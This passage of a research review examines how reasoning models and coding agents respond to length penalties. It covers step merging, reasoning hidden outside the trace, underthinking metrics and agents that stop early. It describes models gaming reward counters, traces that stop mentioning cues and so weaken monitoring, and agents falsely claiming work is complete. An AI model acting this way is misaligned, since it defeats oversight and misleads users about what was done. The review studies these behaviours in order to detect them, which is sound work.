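The main result is a 70% saving in tokens on AIME, but more than half of that saving (5,617 of 10,337 tokens) also occurred without the step penalty. Accuracy on AIME fell by three points, which is one problem out of 30. The 1.5B model also solved one fewer AIME problem while using 65% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose on the other three tests.

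Early in training, the model wrote fewer and slightly longer paragraphs, and its total output shrank. Later the paragraphs grew much longer, their number levelled off, and total output stopped shrinking. By then the model was putting several steps into one paragraph, which reduced the penalty without shortening the output. Wu, Cao and colleagues therefore stop training once outputs stop getting shorter.

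This rule limits the gaming but doesn't prevent it. Paragraphs were already getting longer in the first phase, and the finished model keeps any merging it learned by the stopping point. Wu, Cao and colleagues concede that Step Pruner may still produce overlong paragraphs that are hard to read. The rule also depends on a moderate penalty. At 0.1 per paragraph, ten extra paragraphs cancel the whole reward for a correct answer, and the model started merging paragraphs before it had removed much redundant text. Its outputs ended up longer than with lower penalties. Its MATH500 accuracy stayed high, so an accuracy curve would not have revealed the problem.

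The rule works because Step Pruner does not penalize total tokens, so the model gains nothing by manipulating the token count. With a token penalty, the same rule would have let the ShorterBetter run continue until the trace was empty. A developer who penalizes tokens has to use accuracy to decide when to stop.

To test whether paragraphs are a fair stand-in for steps, Wu, Cao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 count the steps in 2,000 answers and found a correlation of 0.66 with the number of paragraphs. But those answers came from the model before training had rewarded it for merging paragraphs. The prompt also told Gemini how paragraphs were separated and to count even the short ones, which pushes the two counts closer together. A developer who uses such a stand-in should measure the correlation again during training, with a judge that isn't told how the reward counts steps.

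### Text that moves to where it is free

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show directly in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* that reasoning can move from the trace into the answer. They study models that choose whether to write a trace. To encourage the model to skip the trace on easy questions, training gives a higher reward for a correct answer without one. The reward program checks only how the reply begins, so a reply that closes the trace immediately counts as having no trace.

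One such method is AutoThink. After its first stage of training, replies counted as having no reasoning averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, compared with 11,976 for replies with a reasoning trace. In one of the replies counted as having no reasoning, the model closed the trace immediately, reasoned at length with the usual "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then closed the trace again before answering. The gap was wider on AMC23, another set of competition problems, where replies without a trace averaged 3,980 tokens and replies with one averaged 10,114, so some of the replies without a trace may really have been direct.

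To prevent hidden reasoning, Gan and colleagues limit the length of replies without a trace. For each question, they measure the average length of answers that follow a full trace, and set the limit at twice that. A reply over the limit scores worse than a wrong answer. With this limit, replies without a trace averaged 837 tokens over five maths tests, against 5,876 for AutoThink's first stage. When Gan and colleagues removed the limit from their method, the hidden reasoning came back. This is better evidence that the limit works than the comparison with AutoThink, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The limit also made skipping the trace rare, at only 1.7% of the model's AIME replies, so nearly all the saving there came from shorter traces.

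This reward penalized the model for having a trace, regardless of its length. A penalty per trace token creates the same incentive, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly a model would respond to it.

A model can also exploit the unit used to measure length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues that penalized word count. The models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple counter finds very few words.

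A long answer after a thin trace doesn't prove that a length penalty caused the pattern. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, saw the same pattern when they trained models on open-ended tasks without a length penalty. A second model graded the answers, and such graders tend to favour long ones, so the answers grew while the reasoning stayed superficial. To correct this, they penalised answers more than 512 tokens longer than the trace.

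### Whether a short trace still explains the answer

Developers and automated monitors read traces to see why a model gave an answer, so shortening a trace can make it less useful to them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a hard token limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They used three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

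One of their measures is how much the trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer on a similar case. In 11 of the 15 combinations, it helped significantly less after training, and in the worst cases the benefit roughly halved. In three of the others, the trace was 29% to 65% shorter with no loss of benefit. The losses occurred mainly because the models had become less consistent, not because the traces left things out. For example, one model had predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its traces gave glucose as the reason. After training, the traces still gave glucose as the reason, but the model answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose.

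The other measure is whether a monitor that reads only the trace can tell that a planted cue changed the answer. Scores on this measure mostly fell only slightly. When the cue was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model (on a scale from 0 to 1), even with traces up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a misleading sentence in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour answer A, the drop was usually 0.1 or less, but it exceeded 0.2 for all three models at the shortest target length, 512 tokens. At that length, one model often stopped mentioning the cue, and another mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model claimed to have reached on clinical grounds.

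OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) links longer traces to easier monitoring. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of consistency depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. They didn't test agents, and they compared each model with its own starting point rather than with a model given the same maths training without length pressure, so some of the loss may come from the maths training itself.

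### Which curves to plot

All the forms of gaming above are visible if the developer records a few quantities at every checkpoint, on a fixed set of problems sorted by difficulty before training begins:

- total tokens, including the trace, the answer and, for an agent, tool calls and comments in code
- the number of steps and the average tokens per step
- accuracy on easy and hard problems separately
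- the share of replies with an empty trace

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row after the first is a different way the same training run could turn out.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Trace + answer tokens | Paragraphs | Tokens per paragraph | Empty traces | Accuracy, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,600 + 400 = 4,000 | 80 | 50 | 0% | 95% / 50% |
| Real saving | 1,700 + 300 = 2,000 | 40 | 50 | 0% | 95% / 50% |
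| Discarded reasoning | 100 + 300 = 400 | 8 | 50 | 85% | 93% / 22% |
| Merged steps | 3,600 + 400 = 4,000 | 20 | 200 | 0% | 95% / 50% |
| Moved text | 300 + 3,500 = 3,800 | 76 | 50 | 90% | 95% / 50% |

Measuring only trace tokens or only paragraphs can overstate the saving. In the last row, trace tokens fall by 92% but the bill falls by 5%. Merging steps cuts the number of paragraphs by 75% without changing the bill.

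If reasoning disappears and accuracy on hard problems falls, the developer should go back to the last checkpoint before the drop and reduce the penalty on reasoning, at least for hard problems. If accuracy holds up on both easy and hard problems, an empty reasoning trace may be fine.

If tokens per step rise while total tokens stay flat, the model is merging steps. Penalizing total tokens removes the incentive to merge, but it brings back the risk of an empty trace, so the penalty has to be small. Gentler options are to reduce the penalty per step or use an earlier checkpoint.

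If the answer grows as the trace shrinks, the reward should count both, or limit the answer separately for each question as Gan and colleagues did. Another simple warning sign is the share of replies without a trace that contain words like "Wait", which stayed below 10% in Gan and colleagues' method. This share is best kept out of the reward, since a model could learn to avoid the words and keep reasoning. Tests of trace length can also simply cap the answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that judges other models' answers and never needs more than 100 tokens to state its verdict, so the experimenters cap the verdict at 100 tokens to leave no room for further reasoning there.

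Counting all of a model's output doesn't stop it from doing less work. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training Qwen3-4B with a penalty on the combined length of the trace and answer. Laziness and shortcuts became more common, though the experimenters found no critically bad side effects.

Even a real fall in total tokens may show only that the model stopped sooner, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out. They compare paired runs on the same question at matched lengths of reasoning. A developer can do something similar by cutting the old and new models' traces at, say, 1,000 tokens and making each model answer from the reasoning so far. If the new model is right more often, it has learned to reason more compactly. If the two do equally well, the new model has probably just learned to stop earlier.

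As with Step Pruner, the developer also needs the same curves from a run with no length penalty, to see how much shorter the answers would have become during training anyway.

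## Testing reasoning traces for underthinking

To tell whether a model had a good idea and dropped it, someone has to go through the trace, pick out the abandoned ideas, and work out whether any of them would have solved the problem, because curves of length and accuracy don't show this.

### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues at Tencent set out a way to do this in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, published in January 2025. It has four steps:

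1. Split the trace into thoughts. Wang and colleagues collected phrases that QwQ-32B-Preview used when it changed approach, such as "alternatively". Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found these phrases in each trace and decided which ones marked a real change and which were habits of style.
2. Judge each thought. Two more models read the problem, the correct answer and one thought, and rated their confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. If either gave the top rating, the thought counted as correct.
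3. In each wrong answer, find the first correct thought and count the tokens from the start of the response to the end of that thought.
4. Average the wasted share over all wrong answers:

score = mean of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ all tokens)

A wrong answer with no correct thought scores 0, because the model seems never to have had a workable idea.

In one example, QwQ noticed within 411 tokens that the equations in a problem looked like those of two ellipses, which was a sound start. It then moved through 24 more thoughts and guessed a wrong answer after 7,681 tokens. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.946.

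Over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one thought that the judges considered correct. Wrong answers also had 418% more changes of approach than right ones. These are the scores for the two main models:

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview: accuracy, score | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy, score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, hardest level | 84.3%, 0.582 | 92.5%, 0.654 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6%, 0.483 | 73.2%, 0.588 |
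| AIME 2024 | 46.7%, 0.650 | 73.3%, 0.370 |

DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate on all three tests but has the worse underthinking score on two of them. Since the score covers only wrong answers, a stronger model is scored on fewer and harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 gets 73.3% of AIME problems right, so its score there is an average over only eight wrong answers.

### What the score gets wrong

Wang and colleagues tested their judges on the final thoughts of 90 AIME responses, and the judges correctly classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones. A long trace gives them many chances to make a mistake. If they pass 18% of incorrect thoughts and their errors are independent, a trace with six incorrect thoughts has a 70% chance of containing one that they call correct, and a trace with ten has an 87% chance. The errors probably aren't independent, which would make the true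 figures lower, but the finding that over 70% of wrong answers contain a correct thought is still much less certain than it looks. Final thoughts are also easier to judge than abandoned ones, because they usually reach an answer that a judge can compare with the correct one.

A worse problem for anyone applying efficiency pressure is that shortening a trace lowers the score even if the model makes the same mistake. If a length penalty had made QwQ guess after 1,000 tokens in the ellipse example, the score would have fallen from 0.946 to 0.589. If the model had guessed immediately after its first thought, the score would have been 0. In both cases it would still have dropped a good idea and got the problem wrong. A developer who compared scores before and after adding a length penalty could easily mistake the lower score for progress.

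Reporting the share of wrong answers that contain a usable thought is safer, although shorter traces will also lower this figure a little because they give the judges fewer chances to err. The measure can't be applied to turns with no reasoning, which have occurred in Claude Code, because they contain no thoughts to judge.

The score also counts some overthinking as underthinking. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens from five models came after the model had first reached its final answer, mostly rechecking and rephrasing. When that answer is wrong, the rechecking raises the underthinking score, even if the model changed approach only once. Testers therefore need to count changes of approach separately.

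### Newer models

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the number of thoughts shorter than a threshold such as 100 tokens. All six models tested produced many such thoughts, more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. One DeepSeek-R1 trace contained 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. But the measure doesn't account for the quality of the thoughts, so it also counts bad ideas that a model was right to drop after 80 tokens.

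The best recent test is in *SteadyThought*, where Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested whether an abandoned thought could have worked by having the model try to finish it, rather than by asking a judge. They gave the model the question and that one thought, blocked words such as "wait", "but" and "however", and let it continue to an answer. Between 11.6% and 13.8% of the thoughts led to a correct answer and were short enough to use in training.

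This is better than a judge's opinion because it tests what the model can do with the idea. But it doesn't show that the idea was responsible for a correct answer, since a model that often solves a problem from scratch will also often solve it when given a useless first thought. The test lacks a comparison with how often the model succeeds when given only the question.

Models released after Wang and colleagues' first tests abandon lines of reasoning they could finish, but nobody has reliably measured how often this makes them miss the correct answer. Outsiders can't run these tests on models whose providers hide or summarize the trace.

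### Does efficiency pressure cause underthinking?

Wang and colleagues found underthinking in models with no known length penalty, and it made answers longer. A penalty might therefore help by discouraging a model from switching between ideas, or it might do harm by making the model give up on a good idea before finishing it. Alternatively, the link between switching and error might come mostly from hard problems, which cause both.

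Difficulty certainly explains part of it. In Wang and colleagues' own data, models had more thoughts per answer at each higher difficulty level of MATH500. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing only traces that answered the same question. It used 16 traces per question from ten models, on 300 competition maths problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. For most of the models, the longer traces were still less accurate. In all ten, a trace was more likely to be wrong if more of its steps belonged to branches the model had abandoned.

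Feng and colleagues then edited wrong traces to test whether the abandoned branches caused the errors. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, continuing from just after the last abandoned branch gave a correct answer 9.7% of the time, and removing that branch first raised this to 23.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure rose from 16.5% to 27.3%. Abandoned branches do seem to harm the reasoning that follows them. But every edited trace had ended in a wrong answer, so going back to almost any earlier point would probably have helped. Feng and colleagues also counted every abandoned branch as failed, whether or not the idea was good. If most of those ideas were bad, the remedy would be to drop them sooner, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues recommend.

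Changing course can also be productive. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the average number of backtracks per trace stayed at about 24 after reinforcement learning, but in successful attempts it rose from 12.9 to 20.6. Some of that rise may come from the trained model solving harder problems. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that after exploring an idea, models more often monitored or re-analysed it in correct solutions, while in wrong ones they tended to carry on calculating or end early.

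*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that penalizing every reasoning step equally severely lowered accuracy on AIME. The researchers think the penalty kept the model from reasoning as deeply as those problems require. That is plausible, but a drop in accuracy can't show whether the model abandoned good ideas or never had them.

### An experiment that would settle it

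A developer would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a length penalty and one without. The developer needs the unpenalized copy because training alone can change how often a model switches strategies. In *Re²* (2026), traces grew steadily during training with DAPO, a common reinforcement learning method, partly because the model switched strategies more often.

Both copies would then answer each problem in a fixed set many times. The most useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that for Qwen3 models, reasoning length mattered mainly on questions with success rates between 25% and 75%. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer.

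At each point where a trace changes approach or jumps to an answer, the tester runs, say, 20 continuations in which the model must stay with the unfinished idea, 20 in which it can continue or drop the idea, and 20 fresh attempts from the question alone. If staying with the idea gives 12 correct answers, leaving the choice open gives 5 and starting fresh gives 6, the idea was useful and dropping it was a mistake. If starting fresh also gives 12, the idea added nothing. The test includes jumps to an answer because Wang and colleagues' method looks for changes of approach, so it could miss a model that stops early under pressure without changing approach.

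Each explanation predicts something different when the penalized copy is compared with the other on the same problems:

| Effect of the length penalty | Useful ideas dropped for another idea | Useful ideas cut off by an early answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces harmful switching | Fewer | No change | Higher |
| It cuts promising lines short | No change or more | More | Lower |
| None, and difficulty explains the link | No change | No change | No change |

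A penalty could also do the first on some problems and the second on others, so the results need sorting by difficulty.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Peng, Yang and colleagues ran the forced continuations, but didn't compare models that differed only in the length penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) tracked how the mix of backtracking, verification and other behaviours changed as a model trained with a length reward. A drop in backtracking in those counts doesn't show whether the ideas the model abandoned were worth keeping.

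### Making a model stay with an idea

Wang and colleagues' remedy, the thought-switching penalty, changes how the model picks its next token and needs no training. Before each token, a model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The penalty lowers the logit of words that signal a change of approach:

new logit = old logit − α, for a switching word within the first β tokens of a thought

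All other logits stay the same. Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600 using older AIME problems. Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a 50% chance of writing "alternatively" falls to about 5%. The penalty ends after 600 tokens on the same thought.

The table lists results without the penalty, then with it. The results are averages over 32 answers per problem, so the accuracies without the penalty differ from those in the first table.

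| Model and test | Switching words per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 hardest level | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, but larger drops in switching didn't reliably bring larger gains. The largest gain came with the smallest drop, while DeepSeek-R1's switching words fell by more than half and its accuracy rose by only one point. It seems that most of its switches weren't preventing correct answers.

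When Peng, Yang and colleagues retested the penalty on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 62.1% to 58.3%, while Qwen3-32B's barely changed (67.1% to 67.5%). The 8B model's drop is nine answers out of 240, so it could be chance. They also tested a method that makes it nearly impossible for the model to generate words such as "wait" throughout the answer. This method lowered a 14B distilled model's score from 60.4% to 49.2%, which suggests that some of the switching was necessary.

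Prompting models to persist barely changed their accuracy in two studies. Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 not to give up on ideas halfway, and its AIME accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. But their prompt also asked for concise solutions, which added efficiency pressure. Zhang and colleagues asked a 1.5B model only to explore each idea thoroughly, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose only from 28.9% to 29.0%.

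#### Stepping in only when the idea looks good

SmartSwitch, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, is more selective. When the model writes a phrase like "alternatively", a second model scores the thought the first is about to leave. If the score is above 0.7, the program returns to the end of that thought and inserts a sentence encouraging the first model to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem. Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B and from 28.9% to 40.0% for the 1.5B model, which reached 31.3% with the thought-switching penalty.

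I wouldn't rely on these figures. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, three of the five models did worse on AIME 2024 than with no intervention, and QwQ-32B fell to 73.3%. A real effect shouldn't vanish with such a small change. Zhang and colleagues also describe their results as averages over 32 answers per problem, yet all 15 SmartSwitch results on the AIME and AMC sets match a whole number of problems solved. Averages over 32 answers would almost never all come out whole, so the figures may come from single runs.

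Peng, Yang and colleagues train the habit into the model instead. When forcing the model to continue a thought leads to the right answer, they train it to prefer that continuation to what it originally wrote next. The training doesn't penalize token use, but it shortens answers anyway. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 62.1% to 64.6% while its answers shrank from 10,895 tokens to 7,640, and Qwen3-32B's score rose from 67.1% to 73.8%. The models could still abandon a bad idea. When started on a wrong first thought, Qwen3-8B recovered 26.6% of the time after training, compared with 23.5% before.

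However, every answer in these tests was limited to 14,336 tokens. The untrained 8B model averaged 10,895 tokens on AIME, so it probably hit the limit on some problems. Shorter answers would then score better even if the model had not improved at choosing which ideas to pursue. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

### Why choosing the shortest answer can help

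Another remedy is to have the model answer the same question several times and keep the shortest answer. Wang and colleagues tested this idea, which they credit to Raoof and Dimakis. With 16 attempts per problem, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024 from 73.8% to 83.2%. That gain was larger than the gain from a majority vote over 16 attempts (79.7%) and far larger than the gain from the thought-switching penalty.

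*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compared the shortest, the longest and a random answer out of 20. For a later version of DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy on three maths competitions was 83.3% with the shortest answer, 78.2% with a random one and 58.9% with the longest. On GPQA Diamond, the shortest answer was no better than a random one (75.8% and 76.2%).

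Choosing the shortest of several answers can raise accuracy even when forcing a model to write less would lower it, so this is not a reason to make models write less. Suppose that half of a model's attempts find a good approach early, finish in 4,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half wander for 12,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. A single attempt is then right 60% of the time. With four attempts, there is a 94% chance that at least one finds a good approach early, so keeping the shortest raises accuracy to 86%. Capping a single attempt at 4,000 tokens lowers accuracy to 45%, because the cap cuts off the wandering attempts without helping them find a good approach.

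Choosing the shortest answer also uses more tokens in total, so the user pays more, though they wait less. Hassid and colleagues run the attempts side by side and stop them all when the first one finishes. In the invented example, that takes 18,000 tokens on average, compared with 8,000 for a single attempt.

Picking the shortest answer only makes sense among answers to the same question. In Hassid and colleagues' maths tests, models used up to about three times as many tokens on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, correct answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer, so picking the shortest is unlikely to help there.

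Training on naturally short answers may be a gentler way to apply efficiency pressure. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems, using either the shortest of ten answers to each problem or a random one. The model trained on the shortest answers averaged 57.9% on the maths tests, compared with 56.3% for the other model, and used 5.8% fewer tokens. The gain is small, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was half a percentage point lower, but there was no sign that training on short answers made the model abandon ideas too early.

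## Detecting agents that stop too early

An agent's run can end with work undone because the agent announces that the job is finished, stops to ask the user something, runs out of time, or concludes that the job can't be done. A benchmark that scores only the final files gives all four the same low mark, so developers have to look at how each run ended to tell whether an agent stops too early.

### Sorting the endings

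The tester needs a full record of the run and a list of what the job requires, written from the user's request before the run starts. The sorting then takes four steps:

1. Use the harness log to find out what ended the run: a call to a finishing tool, a reply without a tool call, or a limit.
2. Read the agent's last message and note whether it claims completion, admits that work remains, asks a question or reports an obstacle.
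3. Compare the list of requirements with the delivered files and the record. An item that the agent never attempted is missing work. An item that it attempted and got wrong is an ordinary error.
4. If the agent asked a question or gave up, resume the run from its saved state with a reply that adds no information, such as "continue". If the agent then finishes the missing items, it didn't need to stop.

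| How the run ended | What else the tester finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of completion | A required item is missing | Premature stopping with a false report |
| Claim of completion | Every item attempted, some wrong | Ordinary failure |
| Question to the user | "Continue" is enough to finish the job | Premature stopping without a false report |
| Question to the user | The agent needed the answer | Justified halt |
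| Time or step limit | Work remains | Cut off, counted separately |
| Giving up | The obstacle is real and the agent can't get round it | Justified |

Runs that hit a limit need to be counted separately because nobody knows what the agent would have decided. For this reason, *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code to control robots, separates missing claims of success from false ones. Its three configurations claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

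Many harnesses end the run at any reply without a tool call, so the log alone doesn't show whether the agent stopped to ask a question or to claim it had finished. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), qwen3.7-max was given a whole research project and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, having written a hypothesis but no code. In its last message, it said that the first stage was complete and that it was ready for the next instruction. The agent stopped prematurely, but it didn't claim to have done the rest of the project.

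*AgentSWE* (2026) sensibly counts a final report as unsupported only if the record of the run contradicts it, so failing a hidden test isn't enough. When agents had to build or improve other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A tester with little time can therefore check only the reports that claim completion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated completeness was the most common subtype of unfaithful claim, accounting for 110 of roughly 340. One agent reported "All changes are in place" after adding a dropdown to a form, although the page's separate add and edit controls still had plain text boxes.

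Comparing the final answer with the instructions takes less work but catches fewer early stops. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as ending before the last output meets the stated end conditions, including required labels such as "Exact Answer". An agent that opened only 11 files but wrote a report with 80 entries could pass that check.

An agent's run is hardest to judge when the agent gives up. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) treats a report of an obstacle as grounded only if it names the actual obstacle and cites evidence that the agent observed during the run. The check matches words, so it doesn't verify the rest of the report, but it does reject a claim that a password was missing if the agent never tried to find it.

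### The NL2Repo-Bench rates

The most quoted figures on early stopping come from *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025). In each of its 104 tasks, an agent must build a whole Python library, starting from an empty folder and a document of about 18,800 tokens that describes the library. The original project's tests, which the agent never sees, determine the score. The agent can take any number of turns.

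Ding and colleagues define early termination as calling the finish tool before turn 100. Non-finish means the agent never called the tool, because it waited for a user or the session timed out. The third column of figures below is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Finished before turn 100 | Never finished | Finished later | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 4.8% | 70.2 | 13.8% |
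| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 2.1% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 180.7 | 37.0% |

GPT-5 rarely called the finish tool, which makes its early-termination rate look much better than Qwen3-Thinking's. According to Ding and colleagues, it tended to set up part of the project and then ask whether to proceed. When either model did declare itself finished, it did so before turn 100 about nine times in ten. A fair comparison of early-termination rates across models should therefore include only runs that the agent declared finished. The remaining runs should be divided into those that ended with a question and those that timed out.

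The 100-turn cut-off is a poor test of whether work was missing, because the original libraries range from 300 to 120,000 lines. It counts an agent as stopping early if it builds a small library perfectly in 60 turns, but not if it stops at turn 101 with half of a large library missing.

The cut-off misses far more premature stops than it wrongly includes. Qwen3-Thinking fully passed the tests for only one library, so at least 50 of its 51 early finishes left something missing or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 has an early-termination rate of zero, yet it declared 102 libraries finished and only five passed all their tests. Some of the other 97 will have failed because of ordinary errors, such as a function with the wrong arguments, rather than because the agent stopped too early. A much better measure than the turn count would be how many required functions were absent when the agent called the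 finish tool. A program could count these because the benchmark's documents list every function the library needs.

More turns aren't always better, either. Kimi-k2 averaged 275 turns and passed 22.7% of the tests, about the same as GPT-5, which averaged 78 turns. When Ding and colleagues capped Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns, its score rose steadily as they raised the cap from 50 to 200, then barely changed. Without a cap, it averaged 182 turns. A cap below the number of turns an agent would otherwise use therefore causes failures, but no cap caused the early stops in the table.

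### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 reports agentic "laziness", in which models stop working on a problem too early, give incomplete answers or cut corners. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of its context window (the text it can take in at once) it had used. The model learned to wrap up near the limit and keep working when far from it. Anthropic found this effective "along with" other measures, but the card's account of the training gives no rate.

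The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among pilot users' complaints. Anthropic describes the model pausing to ask unnecessary questions and telling users to go to bed, but again gives no rate. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that the same model catches its own bugs "instead of declaring victory early". The two reports are compatible, because a model can stop to ask unnecessary questions without falsely claiming to have finished.

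To measure false reports, Anthropic gave models records of coding runs with failed tests or unbuilt features and asked them to summarize the work. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. The test measures honesty rather than early stopping, since another model had done the work and already stopped. Anthropic notes that the runs were shorter than many of those where the problem appears in real use.

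Nolan reports that OpenAI, too, admitted in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that didn't exist.

Users' own counts are harder to interpret. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. According to *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, her script for detecting early stops, dodged responsibility and needless permission requests flagged nothing in early March 2026 but about ten cases a day by the end of the month. But her team's monthly spending also rose about 120-fold, from $345 to $42,121. The post attributes the extra spending to retries by a worse model. If some of it came from heavier use, the count would have risen even if the model hadn't changed.

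### Four explanations for early stopping

The explanation Bengio and Singhal gave Nolan, pressure for low compute and short answers, is most convincing for long jobs. A token penalty that suits short training tasks may be far too high for a user who leaves an agent running overnight and would pay for small gains. It is also easy to count the tokens an agent uses on a long job but hard to grade how much the extra work improves the result.

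Yuqian Fu, who has trained and evaluated large coding agents with reinforcement learning, blames the grader. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the job done when those passed. The agents were trying to satisfy a shallow check they had imagined, not tampering with the tests or exploiting a loophole. Fu says the habit tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, but gives no rates.

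A shallow grader alone doesn't reward stopping early, though. In the 80-file job, suppose a pass scores 1, opening a file uses 2,000 tokens, and training subtracts 0.000001 per token. If the grader reads only the final report, an agent that skips 69 files scores 0.14 higher than one that opens them all. If the grader also checks three files at random, the agent that skipped files passes only 0.2% of the time, and doing the whole job scores 0.86 higher on average. Without the token penalty, both agents would get the same score from the report-only grader. Stopping early therefore scores higher here only when training penalizes tokens and the grader doesn't check the files. A context limit that ends training runs, or the risk that further edits will break code that already passes, could also give the agent a reason to stop.

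A third possibility is that agents misjudge their progress. Even a small error rate can make early stopping likely in a long job, because one wrong decision to stop ends the run, whereas wrongly continuing only adds a step. An agent that wrongly concludes it is finished at 0.5% of steps has a 63% chance of stopping early in a 200-step job.

The last explanation is loss of context. An agent may forget requirements as the conversation grows, or hurry as it nears its context limit. When a job takes several sessions, the agent may also misread the work from earlier ones. According to notes on *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents in later sessions see the existing progress and declare the entire project finished.

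These explanations predict different results if a developer trains the model again with one thing changed:

| Explanation | Without the efficiency term | With a grader that checks every requirement | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for low compute | Less early stopping | Less, where the extra reward exceeds the charge | Stops come earlier as the charge rises |
| Guessed grader | Less only if the charge made stopping pay | Much less | Easy self-tests just before the end |
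| Misjudged progress | Little change | Less, if the agent learns to check better | Agents also carry on after they have succeeded |
| Lost context | Little change | Little change | Stops cluster late in long runs |

### Which evidence separates them

The closest match to the first column is the LessWrong experiment mentioned earlier, where a penalty on all output made laziness and shortcuts more common in Qwen3-4B. It supports the efficiency explanation, but it involved only one small model. Anthropic also acknowledged that an attempt at concision contributed to the Claude Code complaints. This supports the same explanation, but there were several other faults, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from concision.

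There is good evidence that models sometimes guess at what a grader wants, but little evidence that they do so often. In a review of several hundred thousand training records for Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model speculated about satisfying a grader, in ways that departed from the task, in roughly 0.1% of episodes. It saw no clear instances of similarly overt reasoning in the final model. Claude Mythos Preview, which reviewed the assessment, wrote that no evaluation specifically tested for such gaming, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal. Fu cites an OpenAI experiment in which training on capability tasks raised the rate at which a model stated that it was being tested from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding jobs. A model could still act on a guess about the grader without writing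 it down.

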